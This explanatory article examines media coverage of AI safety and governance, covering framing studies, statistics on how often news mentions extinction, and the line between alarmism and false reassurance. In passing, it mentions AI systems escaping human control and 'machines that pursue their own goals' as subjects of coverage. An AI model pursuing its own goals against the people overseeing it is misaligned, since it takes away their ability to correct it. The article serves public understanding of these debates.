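# How the media report AI safety and governance: serious warning, alarmism and the evidence behind each

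## What is being reported, and who reports it

Media coverage of AI safety and governance is reporting and commentary about the harm artificial intelligence may do and who is responsible for preventing it. AI safety is the work of preventing harm from AI systems. It covers everyday faults, such as a chatbot giving a sick person dangerous advice, and loss of human control, in which people could no longer correct or switch off a system that was acting against their interests. AI governance is the set of laws, company rules and outside checks meant to secure that safety. Outside checks include audits and tests by a government institute of a model (a trained AI program) before its release.

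Much of the coverage concerns a few frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models. The best known are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and all three have published safety frameworks. In these documents, a lab typically names a dangerous ability in advance, such as giving useful help to someone who wants to make a biological weapon. It commits to testing new models for that ability and to strengthening its safeguards if a model has it. The frameworks are useful to reporters because the commitments are in writing, so reporters can check later whether the company kept them.

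### Two kinds of claim

A governance concern is a claim that a named organisation did, or failed to do, something that can be checked against a law, a promise or an accepted standard. In autumn 2025, for example, NBC News reported that OpenAI had quietly made legal threats against nonprofits that had criticised it. According to Tani (2025), in *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms*, OpenAI complained to NBC about who had paid the reporter, not about the reporting itself. Another newsroom could check the report by asking the nonprofits to show it the threats.

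An extinction claim is a claim that AI will or may kill all humans, with or without a date or a probability. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September 2026, warned that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all" before the end of the decade. The physicist Davila Montenegro (2026) quotes those words in *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction* and points out that "could" describes a possible outcome, not a certain one. He also argues that a deadline skips several steps. Dangerous abilities might arrive by 2030, but someone would still have to deploy the systems that have them, the safeguards would have to fail, and the failure would have to kill everyone. Each step needs its own argument, and no internal company document could supply all of them.

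The two kinds of claim often appear in the same article. Someone who leaves a lab because they fear AI could cause human extinction may also say that the lab is breaking its own rules, and a reporter can check whether the lab is breaking them without taking a position on extinction.

### Who covers the subject

Most AI reporting comes from technology outlets such as The Verge, TechCrunch and Ars Technica and from the technology sections of the big newspapers, Shakeel Hashim said in *38.4*, an episode of the AI research podcast AXRP (Filan, 2025). Hashim is a journalist who also worked as grants director at the nonprofit Tarbell Center for AI Journalism. He added that The New York Times, The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal already had reporters assigned to AI. Business reporters cover AI through the labs' money and products, and political reporters cover it through legislation.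 Euractiv, which covers the European Union, followed the negotiation of the EU's AI Act in detail.

Few journalists covered AI full time. In early 2025 Hashim estimated that there were about 20 worldwide, with roughly 100 more covering it part-time. He is an insider whose employer exists to fund more AI journalism, and the figures also depend a good deal on who counts as an AI reporter.

Newsrooms have since hired more people to cover AI. In March 2026 Business Insider hired a senior reporter to cover OpenAI, Anthropic and similar companies, according to a staff memo posted by Roush (2026), who writes about business journalism. Talking Biz News' *A tech columnist departure noted by AI* lists further hires, including an AI bureau chief at The Christian Science Monitor. Bloomberg's editors told their staff that "all tech reporters are effectively AI reporters", in another memo on Roush's site.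 Twenty is almost certainly too low for late 2026. But technology reporters who now cover AI may not know much about safety testing, so the number of people equipped to check a lab's safety claims has probably grown more slowly than the number writing about labs.

A few publications specialise in AI. One is Transformer, which Hashim edits and which covers the politics of advanced AI. The Tarbell Center publishes it but leaves editorial decisions to Transformer's staff. When Hashim spoke to Filan, his weekly digest gave most items a single sentence because he thought too much happened each week for anyone to keep track of it all.

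Opinion writers, broadcasters and podcast hosts reach people who read none of this coverage. A columnist can write about the subject without a source inside a lab. Lennard (2026) needed only executives' public statements to argue that *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*. Broadcasters carry the same material to local audiences. *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* (Brown, 2026), written for the national service Scripps News, also ran on the website of a television station in Norfolk, Virginia. Podcasts range from AXRP, whose listeners mostly know the field already, to public radio programmes for a general audience.

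### Speed, difficulty and access

Journalists who discuss their own coverage of AI complain first about the pace of news. Marisa Porto, who teaches journalism at the University of North Carolina, told Straight Arrow, in *AI is evolving faster than the news can tell you what’s happening*, that companies release models and features so steadily that newsrooms cannot look into any one of them for long. She thinks the later story about whether the product worked goes missing. *AI and the Future of News 2026* (Reuters Institute, 2026) summarises a March 2026 conference where Joanna Kao of the Pulitzer Center, which supports journalism, made the same complaint that reporters write up what people announce and seldom go back to see whether it came true. These are practitioners' impressions, not counts, but the habit would be particularly damaging in governance reporting, because a company can only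 break a safety framework after announcing it, when reporters would have moved on.

Charlie Warzel of The Atlantic described to Straight Arrow a "swarming effect", in which journalists feel that the whole world is discussing a story because it fills their social media feeds. Several of them then write nearly identical articles about one release when they could have been working on different stories.

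AI is technically difficult to report on, and reporters are only partly to blame for how they handle it. *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures*, a 2024 paper on hype among researchers, acknowledges that journalists may lack the background to describe AI accurately even when a researcher has explained it precisely, but it also shows that researchers are often far from precise. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, likened his company's game-playing program AlphaZero to a chess-playing alien. A reporter who quoted him would have been using the best-placed source available, but readers would still have had little idea how the program chose its moves.

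Niamh McIntyre of the Bureau of Investigative Journalism argued at the Reuters Institute event that jargon and mystery scare non-specialist journalists away from covering AI, which benefits AI companies. Akshat Rathi, who covers climate for Bloomberg, was struck by how many AI stories named no expert.

AI labs hold the results of their internal tests, including the record of what went wrong in them, and choose how much to publish. McIntyre's answer is to approach the lowest-paid people in the industry, such as the workers who label data and moderate content, because they may talk more readily than better-paid colleagues. This takes months, so a reporter who has only an afternoon uses what the company sends. *Artificial Intelligence in Brazilian News* (2024) links this lack of time to stories that repeat the claims in public relations material.

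News coverage of AI depended on industry before ChatGPT was released. In *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, Nielsen cites a study of British news from 2018 in which nearly 60% of articles on AI followed an industry product, initiative or announcement. Industry supplied 33% of the distinct sources, almost twice the share from universities. These figures date from before most readers had used a chatbot, and they cannot be taken to describe coverage in 2026.

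Money affects what is reported and who reports it. Hashim named journalism's poor finances as the main reason for thin coverage, and some newsrooms have accepted grant-funded reporters to cover AI. Many publishers also do business with a company they cover. The Algorithmic Bridge lists OpenAI's deals with news organisations, from the Associated Press in July 2023 to The Washington Post in April 2025.

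Reporters also disagree about how much attention the future deserves. Around the time of the 2024 US election, Hashim said that most journalists did not believe in AI that could do nearly everything a human can, and that many saw talk of its imminent arrival as marketing. He thought their suspicion was fair, given how often technologists had oversold their inventions. But he thought the industry's belief was sincere, and he wanted journalists to treat it as a hypothesis and work out what it would mean for the economy, politics and catastrophic risk. Warzel takes nearly the opposite view, that a healthy press should concentrate on what is possible now and leave hypotheticals alone.

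A governance concern easily passes Warzel's test because it is about something that has already happened. An extinction claim fails it, and an editor who applies the test strictly can run such a claim only as news about the person making it. Hashim had noticed this pattern. He said magazines printed sympathetic profiles of people who feared AI, but treated the fear as a curious belief. Filan, his interviewer, compared them to profiles of Christians who expect the end times, which newspapers don't follow with a column on which presidential candidate would bring the Second Coming sooner. Filan was willing to bet that no recent column had asked whether Kamala Harris or Donald Trump would handle an AI catastrophe better, though one appeared a few days after the recording.

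Warzel's test protects readers from a lot of salesmanship, but AI develops quickly, so an ability that is hypothetical when a reporter starts an investigation may be on sale before the article comes out.

### From the pause letter to September 2026

News coverage of AI grew enormously in 2023, the year after ChatGPT's release, and two short documents brought extinction into it. The first was an open letter of 22 March 2023 from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that warns about AI risks. The institute asked labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023) quotes the letter's description of labs "locked in an out-of-control race". Bengio, who signed the letter, founded the Mila research institute in Quebec and is among the most cited computer scientists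 alive. *The Pause Letter* (Aguirre, 2024) reports more than 30,000 signatures, and the letter made headlines around the world.

The request, which the labs did not follow, was narrower than the phrase "pause AI" suggests. On 31 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute explained in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* that it was not seeking a halt to all AI research or to the use of products already on the market.

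On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, published the second document, a 22-word statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories Bengio, his fellow Turing Award winner Geoffrey Hinton, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Meta's leaders did not sign. Reporters could now quote the makers of a product warning that it might end humanity, and the statement was short enough to print in full, as in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023).

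The statement was deliberately short. The signatories did not all agree on what the threat looked like or how to stop it, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Q&A* (2023), and Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, said that a long list of remedies would have diluted the message. So the statement gave no mechanism, probability or date. Someone could sign it while thinking extinction very unlikely, as long as they thought the chance worth reducing. Some critics saw the statement as a diversion. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, wrote that "AI bros" were shouting about a monster to draw attention away from data theft and energy use. In June *Time* put the words "The End of Humanity" on its cover, above a question about how real the risk was.

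In 2024 and 2025, more of the notable stories were about what companies had done. Vox revealed in 2024 that OpenAI had bound departing staff with restrictive secrecy agreements, which the company soon changed. Hashim and a colleague examined misleading claims that the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li had made about SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill. NBC reported on the legal threats in 2025. By then, according to Tani, OpenAI had hired experienced political staff and taken a harder line with the press. Tani also describes a change in its chief executive, Sam Altman, who was reflective in a 2021 interview with The New York Times but later combative on stage with two of the paper's podcast hosts.

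Events up to this point roughly fit a cycle that Felix Simon of the Oxford Internet Institute described in 2023. It begins with wild promises about a new technology, which the media then present as leading to either utopia or dystopia. After some months, more careful reporting appears and the excitement cools. In September 2026 the excitement returned, this time prompted by a resignation rather than a new technology.

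Within days, the media were again reporting warnings of extinction. Brown's report for Scripps appeared on 17 September, and its summary said that, according to people in the industry, AI could exterminate humanity within the decade. The signatories of the 2023 warning had given no timeframe. A day after Brown's report, the public radio programme On the Media released WNYC's *How Extinction Entered the AI Debate*, in which a New Yorker writer discussed rival accounts of AI, some that exaggerate its power and others that play it down. In The Irish Times, *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?* (Linehan, 2026) discussed the coverage itself, which the article's summary called "uncomfortably short on answers".

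## Frames: what studies of AI coverage have measured

Some critics call AI coverage alarmist, and others call it free advertising for the labs. Both claims cover many thousands of articles, far more than any critic could have read, so researchers test them by sampling articles and counting what they find. Much of this research uses the idea of a frame, which is the selection and emphasis by which a journalist conveys what the problem is, who caused it, how to judge it and what should be done.

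The definition comes from a 1993 journal article by Robert Entman, an American scholar of political communication. He wrote that frames have four functions, which are to define a problem, identify its cause, make a moral judgement and recommend a remedy. An article need not do all four, and may describe a problem at length without offering a remedy. Entman thought that what a text omits can matter as much as what it includes.

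A frame differs from an article's topic, such as AI safety or AI and jobs, and from its tone, which is how favourable the article is. It also differs from agenda-setting, a term Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw introduced in 1972 for the influence that the amount of coverage has on which issues people think are important. An editor who runs ten articles on AI safety instead of two may make readers care more about it, but the ten articles could still disagree completely about who is to blame.

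Sociologists use "frame" more broadly, for the shared patterns of interpretation by which people make sense of events. Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, studied frames of this kind by combining computer analysis of millions of newspaper articles and social media posts with 57 interviews of AI professionals. One of the main debates they identify is whether to slow or speed up AI development. They call it a "framing contest" when professionals, users and journalists promote rival frames, so the frame a reporter picks is often one that somebody else is already promoting.

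### One missed test in four frames

Suppose a frontier lab has promised in its safety framework to finish testing each new model for the ability to help someone make a biological weapon before releasing it. The lab releases a model, finishes the test eleven days later and finds no dangerous ability. Four newspapers receive these facts.

| Frame | Opening sentence | Problem | Cause | Moral judgement | Remedy |
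|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broken promise | "The lab released its newest model eleven days before finishing a safety test that it had promised to finish first." | A company broke a written commitment | Managers who put the launch first | The company did wrong | Outside audits and penalties |
| Race with China | "Under pressure from Chinese rivals, an American lab released its newest model before completing a safety test." | America may lose its lead | Foreign competition | The company's haste is understandable | Faster testing, with government help |
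| Runaway machine | "For eleven days, one of the most powerful AIs ever built was loose in the world before its makers knew what it could do." | People are losing control of AI | The growing power of the technology | Building it is reckless | A halt to development |
| Business setback | "The lab faces awkward questions from corporate customers after releasing its newest model ahead of a safety test." | Customers may lose confidence | Poor planning | The mistake is embarrassing | Better-managed launches |

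A researcher who recorded only topics would file all four articles under AI safety, and one who recorded only tone would probably mark all four as negative. Neither would notice that the lab's managers are accountable for a decision in the broken-promise article, while the cause in the runaway-machine article is the technology's own power. The writer of the runaway-machine article also has little reason to mention that the test found nothing dangerous.

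The facts support some of these frames better than others. Anyone can check the broken-promise frame by comparing two dates with the text of the safety framework. None of the facts concern China, so a reporter would need separate evidence that competition with China caused the early release. The runaway-machine frame needs the most extra evidence, because it turns a governance concern about one late test into a suggestion that humanity is losing control.

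### Coverage before ChatGPT

A content analysis sorts a sample of texts into categories according to written rules. Usually two or more people, called coders, sort some of the same texts separately so that the researchers can see how often the coders agree.

In 2023, Brause, Zeng, Schäfer and colleagues reviewed 30 early studies of AI coverage and found that economic angles predominated. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, describes an analysis of The New York Times from 1986 to 2016, which found that largely optimistic reporting became more critical and focused more on ethics. Anthis and colleagues note that the same analysis found hopes for healthcare alongside growing concern about losing control of AI, so that concern was in the newspaper well before the open letters of 2023.

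*Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) gives the most detailed picture of coverage just before ChatGPT. Three graduate students coded 208 articles from July 2021 to June 2022 that had AI as a central topic: 100 from The Wall Street Journal, 60 from The New York Times and 48 from The Washington Post. They recorded whether each article emphasised the benefits of AI or its costs, which kinds of cost it mentioned, and whom it quoted. The emphasis on benefits or costs is closer to tone than to Entman's four functions.

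Benefits dominated in 46% of the articles and costs in 37%, but the newspapers differed widely. The Wall Street Journal emphasised benefits in 58% of its articles and costs in 27%. The Washington Post emphasised benefits in 29% and costs in 50%, and The New York Times emphasised benefits in 38% and costs in 43%.

Most of the concerns were mundane. The coders found complaints about AI's shortcomings in 53% of the articles and concerns about power, regulation and oversight in 27%. Only five of the 208 articles mentioned massive job losses, and few mentioned a threat to humanity's existence. A broader category, for unforeseen risks and AI as a "run-away train", accounted for 9%.

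Articles' emphasis differed much more by whom they quoted than by which newspaper published them. Of the 52 articles that quoted only people with a stake in the AI product under discussion, 71% emphasised benefits, compared with 12% of the 41 articles that quoted nobody with such a stake. This is a correlation, and part of it arises because an article about a new product will naturally quote the people who made it and describe what it is good for. Reporters also did not always adopt their sources' emphasis. Among articles that quoted only people with a stake, 38% of those in The New York Times emphasised costs, compared with 7% in The Wall Street Journal.

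Former employees of technology companies, the kind of source behind the coverage of September 2026, appeared in 32 articles, while activists appeared in only eight. Costs dominated in 56% of the articles that included former employees.

### How often the news mentions extinction

ChatGPT led to far more articles about AI than students could read and classify, so researchers began to use language models for the task. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) collected English-language articles published online between January 2022 and October 2024. They had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, summarise every harm that an article attributed to AI. The model found harms in 16,312 articles from 27 countries, then sorted the harms into categories that two of the researchers had tested by hand on 1,060 examples.

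Societal risks, mainly economic harm and deception, appeared in 50.6% of the articles. Legal and rights-related risks, such as discrimination and privacy violations, appeared in 32.9%. Existential risks appeared in 7.2%. The North American figures were almost the same, at 50.9% for societal risks, 32.9% for legal and 6.7% for existential. An article could count towards several categories.

These are shares of articles that reported some harm, so they overstate how common the subject was in AI news as a whole. The articles that mentioned an existential risk come to just under 3% of the 42,853 articles about AI that the researchers started with.

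The meaning of the figure also depends on what counted as existential. The paper defines the category as the potential extinction of humanity or collapse of civilisation, which is close to an extinction claim. But its examples are looser, and include a loss of control that leads to war or cyber conflict. In the GPT-4o instructions as the paper prints them, the definition next to the label for existential threats concerns unequal access to AI and nearly repeats the definition of ethical impacts. This may be a printing mistake. If the model did receive that text, it seems to have used the label rather than the definition, because it recognised 95% of the examples that the human coders had called existential. However, the coders had put a quarter of the test items it labelled existential in other categories, so 7.2% is more likely to be too high than too low.

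The classification worked less well for governance. The human coders put 65 of their 1,060 examples under AI governance and 38 under existential risk, but GPT-4o recognised barely half of the governance examples, and the researchers left that category out of their main results. The category covered harm from policies and regulations, so a lab that broke its own safety framework might not have counted anyway. The main results therefore include no figure for governance concerns to compare with the 6.7%, and can't show which the North American press reported more.

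The researchers could not download almost three-quarters of the articles they had selected, because the articles were missing or behind paywalls or sign-up pages. The sample included no articles from Latin America and none in languages other than English. Because the study covered only online articles, it also missed coverage on television, radio and podcasts.

### Differences between countries

Europe and the Middle East had the highest share of existential risks in the 27-country study, at 9.0%, and Africa had the lowest. The United Kingdom and Ireland supplied 87% of the European articles that the researchers downloaded, while Germany supplied 253 articles and France 217. The European figure therefore describes the British and Irish press much better than the continent's press as a whole. Israel supplied more than nine-tenths of the Middle Eastern articles.

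Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, looked more closely at the United States, the United Kingdom, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. They again used GPT-4o, which matched the human coders better this time, to sort the harms in 12,385 articles into seven categories from an existing catalogue of AI risks. South African outlets mentioned socioeconomic and environmental harm most often, in 44.7% of their articles, compared with 25.2% in Israel. British outlets mentioned malicious use of AI (38.0%) slightly more often than socioeconomic and environmental harm (36.8%).

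The catalogue's category for the safety, failures and limitations of AI systems accounted for 20.1% of American articles and 14.8% of Indian ones. This category covers both machines that pursue their own goals and chatbots that make arithmetic mistakes, and the catalogue has no separate category for extinction, so the 20.1% doesn't measure how often American newspapers warned of catastrophe. The study also covers the same months and draws on the same news database as the 27-country study, so agreement between their findings is weaker support than agreement between two independent samples would be.

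English-language samples can miss big national differences. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* cites a 2024 analysis of Chinese state-aligned media that found consistent optimism and national pride, with hardly any mention of risk. Daily Maverick (2025) reported that technical and economic framing dominated African news, often through Western voices, and that articles seldom discussed specifically African needs. Newspapers that take their AI stories from abroad are likely to adopt the frames used in those stories.

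*The Many Morals of AI* (2026) compared regions and found that North American reports on AI put more weight on stories of caution than on innovation or collaboration. North American news was also more negative in general, so some of this caution probably has little to do with AI. Caution also covers much more than extinction, which North American outlets mentioned less often than European ones in the 27-country study.

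### Differences between left and right

In their six-country study, Allaham and colleagues also compared American outlets by political leaning, using ratings from the website Media Bias Fact Check. The figures below are shares of articles that reported some harm from AI.

| Harm | Left-leaning outlets | Right-leaning outlets |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use of AI | 36.2% | 43.1% |
| Discrimination and toxic content | 24.9% | 36.1% |
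| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | 36.7% | 25.7% |
| Misinformation | 21.6% | 20.8% |

An article's topic reveals little about its frame. The row on discrimination, for example, groups articles whose writers disagree about who the victims are. Right-leaning outlets reported that Google's Gemini had portrayed America's founding fathers as people of colour, and that ChatGPT's answers might be skewed against conservatives. Left-leaning outlets reported that mortgage algorithms had turned down applicants of colour, and that police had wrongly arrested a woman who was eight months pregnant after a facial recognition tool flagged her.

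Outlets were similarly split over the safety of AI systems. Left-leaning outlets concentrated on the systems' unreliability, such as ChatGPT's dependence on "crude guardrails that can be easily broken". Right-leaning ones concentrated on dangerous abilities that might cause mass harm or extinction. The researchers illustrate this contrast with quotations but do not quantify it. They did count existential risks in their 27-country study, where these appeared in 9.1% of articles in right-leaning outlets and 6.8% in left-leaning ones, a modest gap. The same study's higher figure of 23.1% for right-leaning outlets in Australia and New Zealand comes from a group of outlets that barely appears in the sample.

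The choice of outlets may explain some of the American contrast. Right-leaning outlets supplied only about 6% of the American articles, and most of those came from Hot Air, NewsBusters and The Daily Caller, which publish a lot of political commentary. About a third of the left-leaning articles came from Mashable, which covers consumer technology and would report chatbots' mistakes whatever its politics. The right-leaning group also excluded Fox Business, which was classed as right-of-centre.

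The comparison does at least make it hard to treat fear of extinction as a left-wing cause in the American press of those years.

### Who is responsible, and what can be done

Most of these studies measure which problems the press reports. Fewer measure the other three parts of Entman's definition (cause, judgement and remedy), which would distinguish a story about a broken promise from one about an AI system out of control.

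*Framing Generative AI* (Lee and Park, 2026) analysed whom The New York Times and The Wall Street Journal quoted about generative AI, and whom the newspapers held responsible for causing its ethical problems and for solving them. The newspapers assigned responsibility to society more often than to individuals. That fits a subject in which a single user can change very little, but responsibility at the level of society can still be vague. Blaming weak regulation and naming a lab that skipped a test both place responsibility beyond individuals, but only the second gives a regulator a specific failure to investigate.

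Governance was a recognisable part of American coverage by 2024. *Artificial Intelligence in 2024* (2025), a Virginia Tech thesis, sorted 300 randomly selected articles from the same two papers and The Washington Post into eight frames, including "Policy and Governance", "AI Boom vs. Bubble", "Work and Automation" and "Environmental Impact". Several of these are closer to topics than to frames in Entman's sense, since a reader cannot learn from the words "environmental impact" who caused the damage or what to do about it.

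João Magalhães of the University of Manchester and Rik Smit of the University of Groningen examined AI coverage in The New York Times, the Dutch paper De Volkskrant and Brazil's Folha de S.Paulo from June 2020 to September 2023. According to the University of Manchester's summary, *Less hype, more drama*, they found less simple hype than they had been led to expect. Reporters in all three countries treated AI's arrival as unavoidable and its course as uncertain. Comparisons with nuclear weapons and climate change were common. Magalhães and Smit call the result a "mediated technological drama", in which governments, companies, experts and citizens struggle over the technology and journalists take part in the story as well as reporting it. Their criticism of the press concerns its coverage of remedies.

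Magalhães argues that journalists ended up serving big technology companies by presenting AI as inevitable, and that they should have given more space to people who want to resist it. The point about inevitability is a good one, because when coverage presents a technology as unstoppable, adapting seems the only remedy, and readers may never learn that some of what is happening is a company's decision. The call for more space is open to doubt, since a reporter who thinks AI will spread regardless may be right. The study identifies a recurring way of writing but does not establish what share of articles used it.

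### Two opposite complaints

Some critics complain that the press exaggerates the dangers of AI. *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'* (Bode, September 2026) accused the press of spending weeks falsely telling the public that software had become aware and was about to kill everyone. Others complain that reporters repeat company hype. Nielsen acknowledged "plenty of sensationalist coverage focused on killer robots" but thought the research better supported the complaint about hype.

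Even among articles from 2022 to 2024 that reported some harm from AI, more than nine in ten did not mention an existential risk. Allaham and colleagues concluded that the press was more concerned with harms already under way. The picture of a press preoccupied with AI doom therefore fits these years poorly. Coverage was even calmer in the year before ChatGPT's release.

These figures measure how often a subject appears, but a reader's impression depends heavily on how prominently it appears. A sentence about extinction near the end of a long article counts the same as a *Time* cover with the words "The End of Humanity" on it. An average over 34 months can also hide a few weeks of very heavy coverage, as may have occurred when the Center for AI Safety published its statement in May 2023. Bode's accusation is about a few such weeks, so a low average for earlier years cannot refute it.

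Vicsek and colleagues found little hype in newspaper coverage of AI, if hype means journalists writing in superlatives. Most of the articles they studied contained no grand promises, and more articles described AI as a disappointment than made such promises. The promises usually took up a sentence or two and came from people in the industry with a stake in the product. The Wall Street Journal, the most favourable to AI of the three papers, ran articles criticising AI hype.

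The complaint has better support if it means that reporters depend on companies for their material. A quarter of the articles in that sample quoted only people with a stake in the product. *AI Hype in Journalism*, the introduction to a collection of research on the subject, goes further, arguing that hype is built into journalism's own norms as well as the industry's rhetoric. Counting superlatives would not detect that kind of hype. But the sample comes from a lull in AI news, and studies of coverage after ChatGPT's release have conflicting findings. According to Vicsek and colleagues, some found more attention to risk than before and one found that favourable coverage still dominated, but most analysed only headlines or parts of articles.

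Both complaints can also be true of the same article. Bode thinks the technology industry persuaded the press to publish the doomsday talk. When a newspaper prints a lab head's warning of extinction, a coder records an existential risk, even though the reporter has repeated what a company said. The 27-country figures do not distinguish that article from one in which the warning comes from a scientist with no commercial interest.

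None of these studies measured the coverage that Bode was attacking. Both samples that Allaham and colleagues collected end in October 2024, almost two years before Jacob Coxon left Anthropic. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC, 2025) collected a larger set of 293,729 articles on generative AI from mainstream European media, but it ends in July 2025. Until someone samples the coverage from September 2026, claims about how much of it was alarmist will rest on the articles that each critic happened to see.

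## Alarmism, false reassurance and false balance

Alarmism is warning with more certainty, severity or urgency than the evidence supports. A critic who alleges it therefore has to compare an article's claims with what people knew when it appeared. Counting articles cannot show whether coverage was alarmist, because a thousand articles about a danger may all be accurate.

A journalist can exaggerate the certainty, severity or urgency of a warning separately. Jacob Coxon said that AI "could" kill everyone by the end of the decade, and a headline writer who changes the word to "will" adds certainty. A reporter who moves from a program's skill at breaking into computers to the death of humanity adds severity, unless the article explains how that skill would lead to that outcome. A reporter who gives an undated danger a four-year deadline adds urgency.

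A critic can check for alarmism word by word, as Risbey (2008) did for climate change in *The new climate discourse*. He compared the ordinary meanings of terms such as "catastrophic", "rapid", "urgent" and "irreversible" with the research. On balance, he judged the terms consistent with the science, and so alarming but not alarmist. He also acknowledged that all the terms are imprecise, and a stricter judge might have wanted more evidence before accepting "catastrophic".

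An article isn't alarmist just because it frightens readers, though they often call it that. Some subjects, such as what a nuclear weapon does to a city, are frightening however carefully a journalist handles them. An emotional tone doesn't prove exaggeration either, since a researcher may weep on television while giving a modest, well-supported estimate. A researcher may also overstate the danger tenfold in a calm voice. Sensationalism differs from exaggeration because it means choosing and presenting material to excite an audience. An editor who puts a picture of a killer robot above a sober report on chatbot testing is being sensational even if every sentence of the report is true.

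HuffPost's *Will the Real Global Warming Alarmists Please Stand Up?* distinguishes alarmists from people who raise the alarm about a genuine threat. Its example is someone who shouts "Fire!" in a cinema, who is a hero or a villain depending on whether there is a fire. That test can only be applied afterwards, and it ignores what the person knew when they shouted. Someone who smelled smoke was right to shout even if it came from burnt popcorn, and shouting as a joke was wrong even if a fire happened to start.

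Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues, in *Climate change prediction* (2013), describe a reasonable warning that proved to be a false alarm. In January 1992 NASA scientists found very high levels of chlorine monoxide, a sign of coming ozone loss, above the Arctic. They warned in February that a major ozone hole could open that spring. But the late winter was warmer than expected, so the cloud particles on which the key reactions take place did not form, and no hole appeared. An editorial in The Washington Times accused NASA of crying wolf. The paper found nothing wrong with the science behind the warning. In the winter of 2010–11 the Arctic did lose enough ozone to produce a hole comparable to some of those over Antarctica.

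After the criticism, a NASA spokesman said the agency would put out no more press releases on the subject until it had "a complete story to tell". That policy would prevent embarrassment, but it would also delay any warning until the evidence was complete, when it might be too late to act.

People who accuse others of alarmism can exaggerate too. According to Nerlich (2013), such accusations became common as soon as climate science turned into climate politics, around 1988. Critics have often quoted the climate scientist Stephen Schneider as saying that scientists must offer scary scenarios and barely mention their doubts, but they left out his qualification. In the full passage, which Brysse and colleagues reprint, Schneider described a conflict between the need for media coverage and the duty to tell the whole truth. He said each scientist had to find a balance between being effective and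 being honest, and added, "I hope that means being both."

### Playing a danger down

False reassurance, the opposite of alarmism, means playing down a danger more than the evidence supports. In late January 2020, BuzzFeed News told readers to worry about flu instead of the new coronavirus. A few days later, a Washington Post headline called flu a much bigger threat to Americans, "for now".

The comparison was correct as a count of patients. The United States had confirmed only a handful of coronavirus cases, while flu kills thousands of Americans every year. But nobody knew what the new virus would do, whereas doctors knew roughly what to expect from flu that winter. The virus was spreading quickly, there was no vaccine, and China had already sealed off Wuhan, a city of about 11 million people. The evidence supported the claim that flu was the greater danger that week, but also that this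 might soon change. The Post hinted at that possible change with "for now", but the advice not to worry left it out.

Experts can be falsely reassuring too. Brysse and colleagues reviewed comparisons of what later happened with forecasts by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. In 2001 the panel projected that sea levels would rise by less than 2 millimetres a year, but between 1993 and 2006 they rose by 3.3 millimetres a year. In its 2007 report the panel projected a rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by 2100, but left out any rapid change in the flow of the polar ice sheets because it could not model this reliably. Soon afterwards some scientists published estimates as high as two metres.

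The panel's first report projected more warming and a faster rise in sea level than followed. But Brysse and her colleagues saw a tendency towards caution in the later reports, which they called "erring on the side of least drama". They think scientists demand more evidence for a dramatic conclusion than for a dull one, partly from fear of ridicule and partly because their profession values restraint. Oreskes and Lewandowsky (2015), in *Reticence, Accuracy and Efficacy*, argue that such reticence affects accuracy as well as style, because an estimate that is too low is as inaccurate as one that is too high by the same amount.

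The sample is small and comes almost entirely from climate science, so it can't show that AI researchers understate their fears. Many of them also work for companies with a commercial interest in how powerful AI seems. The study does show that an accusation of alarmism can be tested when the forecast has a number and a date.

Commentary on AI can also be falsely reassuring when it treats uncertain claims as settled. Joe Buccino, a retired US Army colonel, complained in RealClearWorld in early 2026 that people who warn of catastrophe treat uncertainty as certainty. In the same article he stated flatly, without giving evidence, that AI "has no agency", does not spontaneously develop goals and is far more manageable than nuclear weapons. Davila Montenegro makes a related point about people who call AI harmless because it has no feelings. An assessor can study what a system does and its effects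 without deciding whether it feels anything.

### When a warning is worth issuing

Statisticians distinguish between believing in an effect that is not real (a Type 1 error) and missing one that is (a Type 2 error). Their usual methods guard more strictly against the first. That suits laboratory work, where a missed discovery can still be made later. For a flood or an epidemic, which error to guard against more strictly depends on how much damage each would do.

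A simple rule compares the two. A warning is worth issuing when

probability of the harm × loss that a response would avoid > cost of the response.

Suppose a town has a 1% chance of a flood this year. The flood would do 1,000 units of damage, but sandbags costing 5 units could prevent all of it. The expected saving is 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 units, which is more than the sandbags cost, so the town's engineer should give the warning. If 100 such towns act on this warning, they spend 500 units in total. On average, one of them floods, and its sandbags prevent 1,000 units of damage.

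The other 99 towns buy sandbags and stay dry. A reporter who visited them afterwards might conclude that the engineers were alarmists because no flood came, but every engineer was right to give the warning. A warning is worthwhile unless the chance of a flood is below 5 ÷ 1,000, or 0.5%.

A warning can also justify action when experts disagree about the probability. If one engineer puts the chance at 0.1% and an equally credible one puts it at 2%, their average is 1.05% and the sandbags are still worth buying. But it also matters how much of the loss can be avoided. If sandbags would prevent only 400 of the 1,000, the expected saving falls to about 4 and they are no longer worth buying.

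The rule determines whether to warn, but not how to word the warning. An engineer who announces that the river *will* flood is being alarmist, even if buying sandbags is the right decision. A reporter can make the same mistake about an AI danger that deserves attention. The harm a warning can do is also easy to underestimate. Warnings frighten people, and false alarms may teach them to ignore later warnings.

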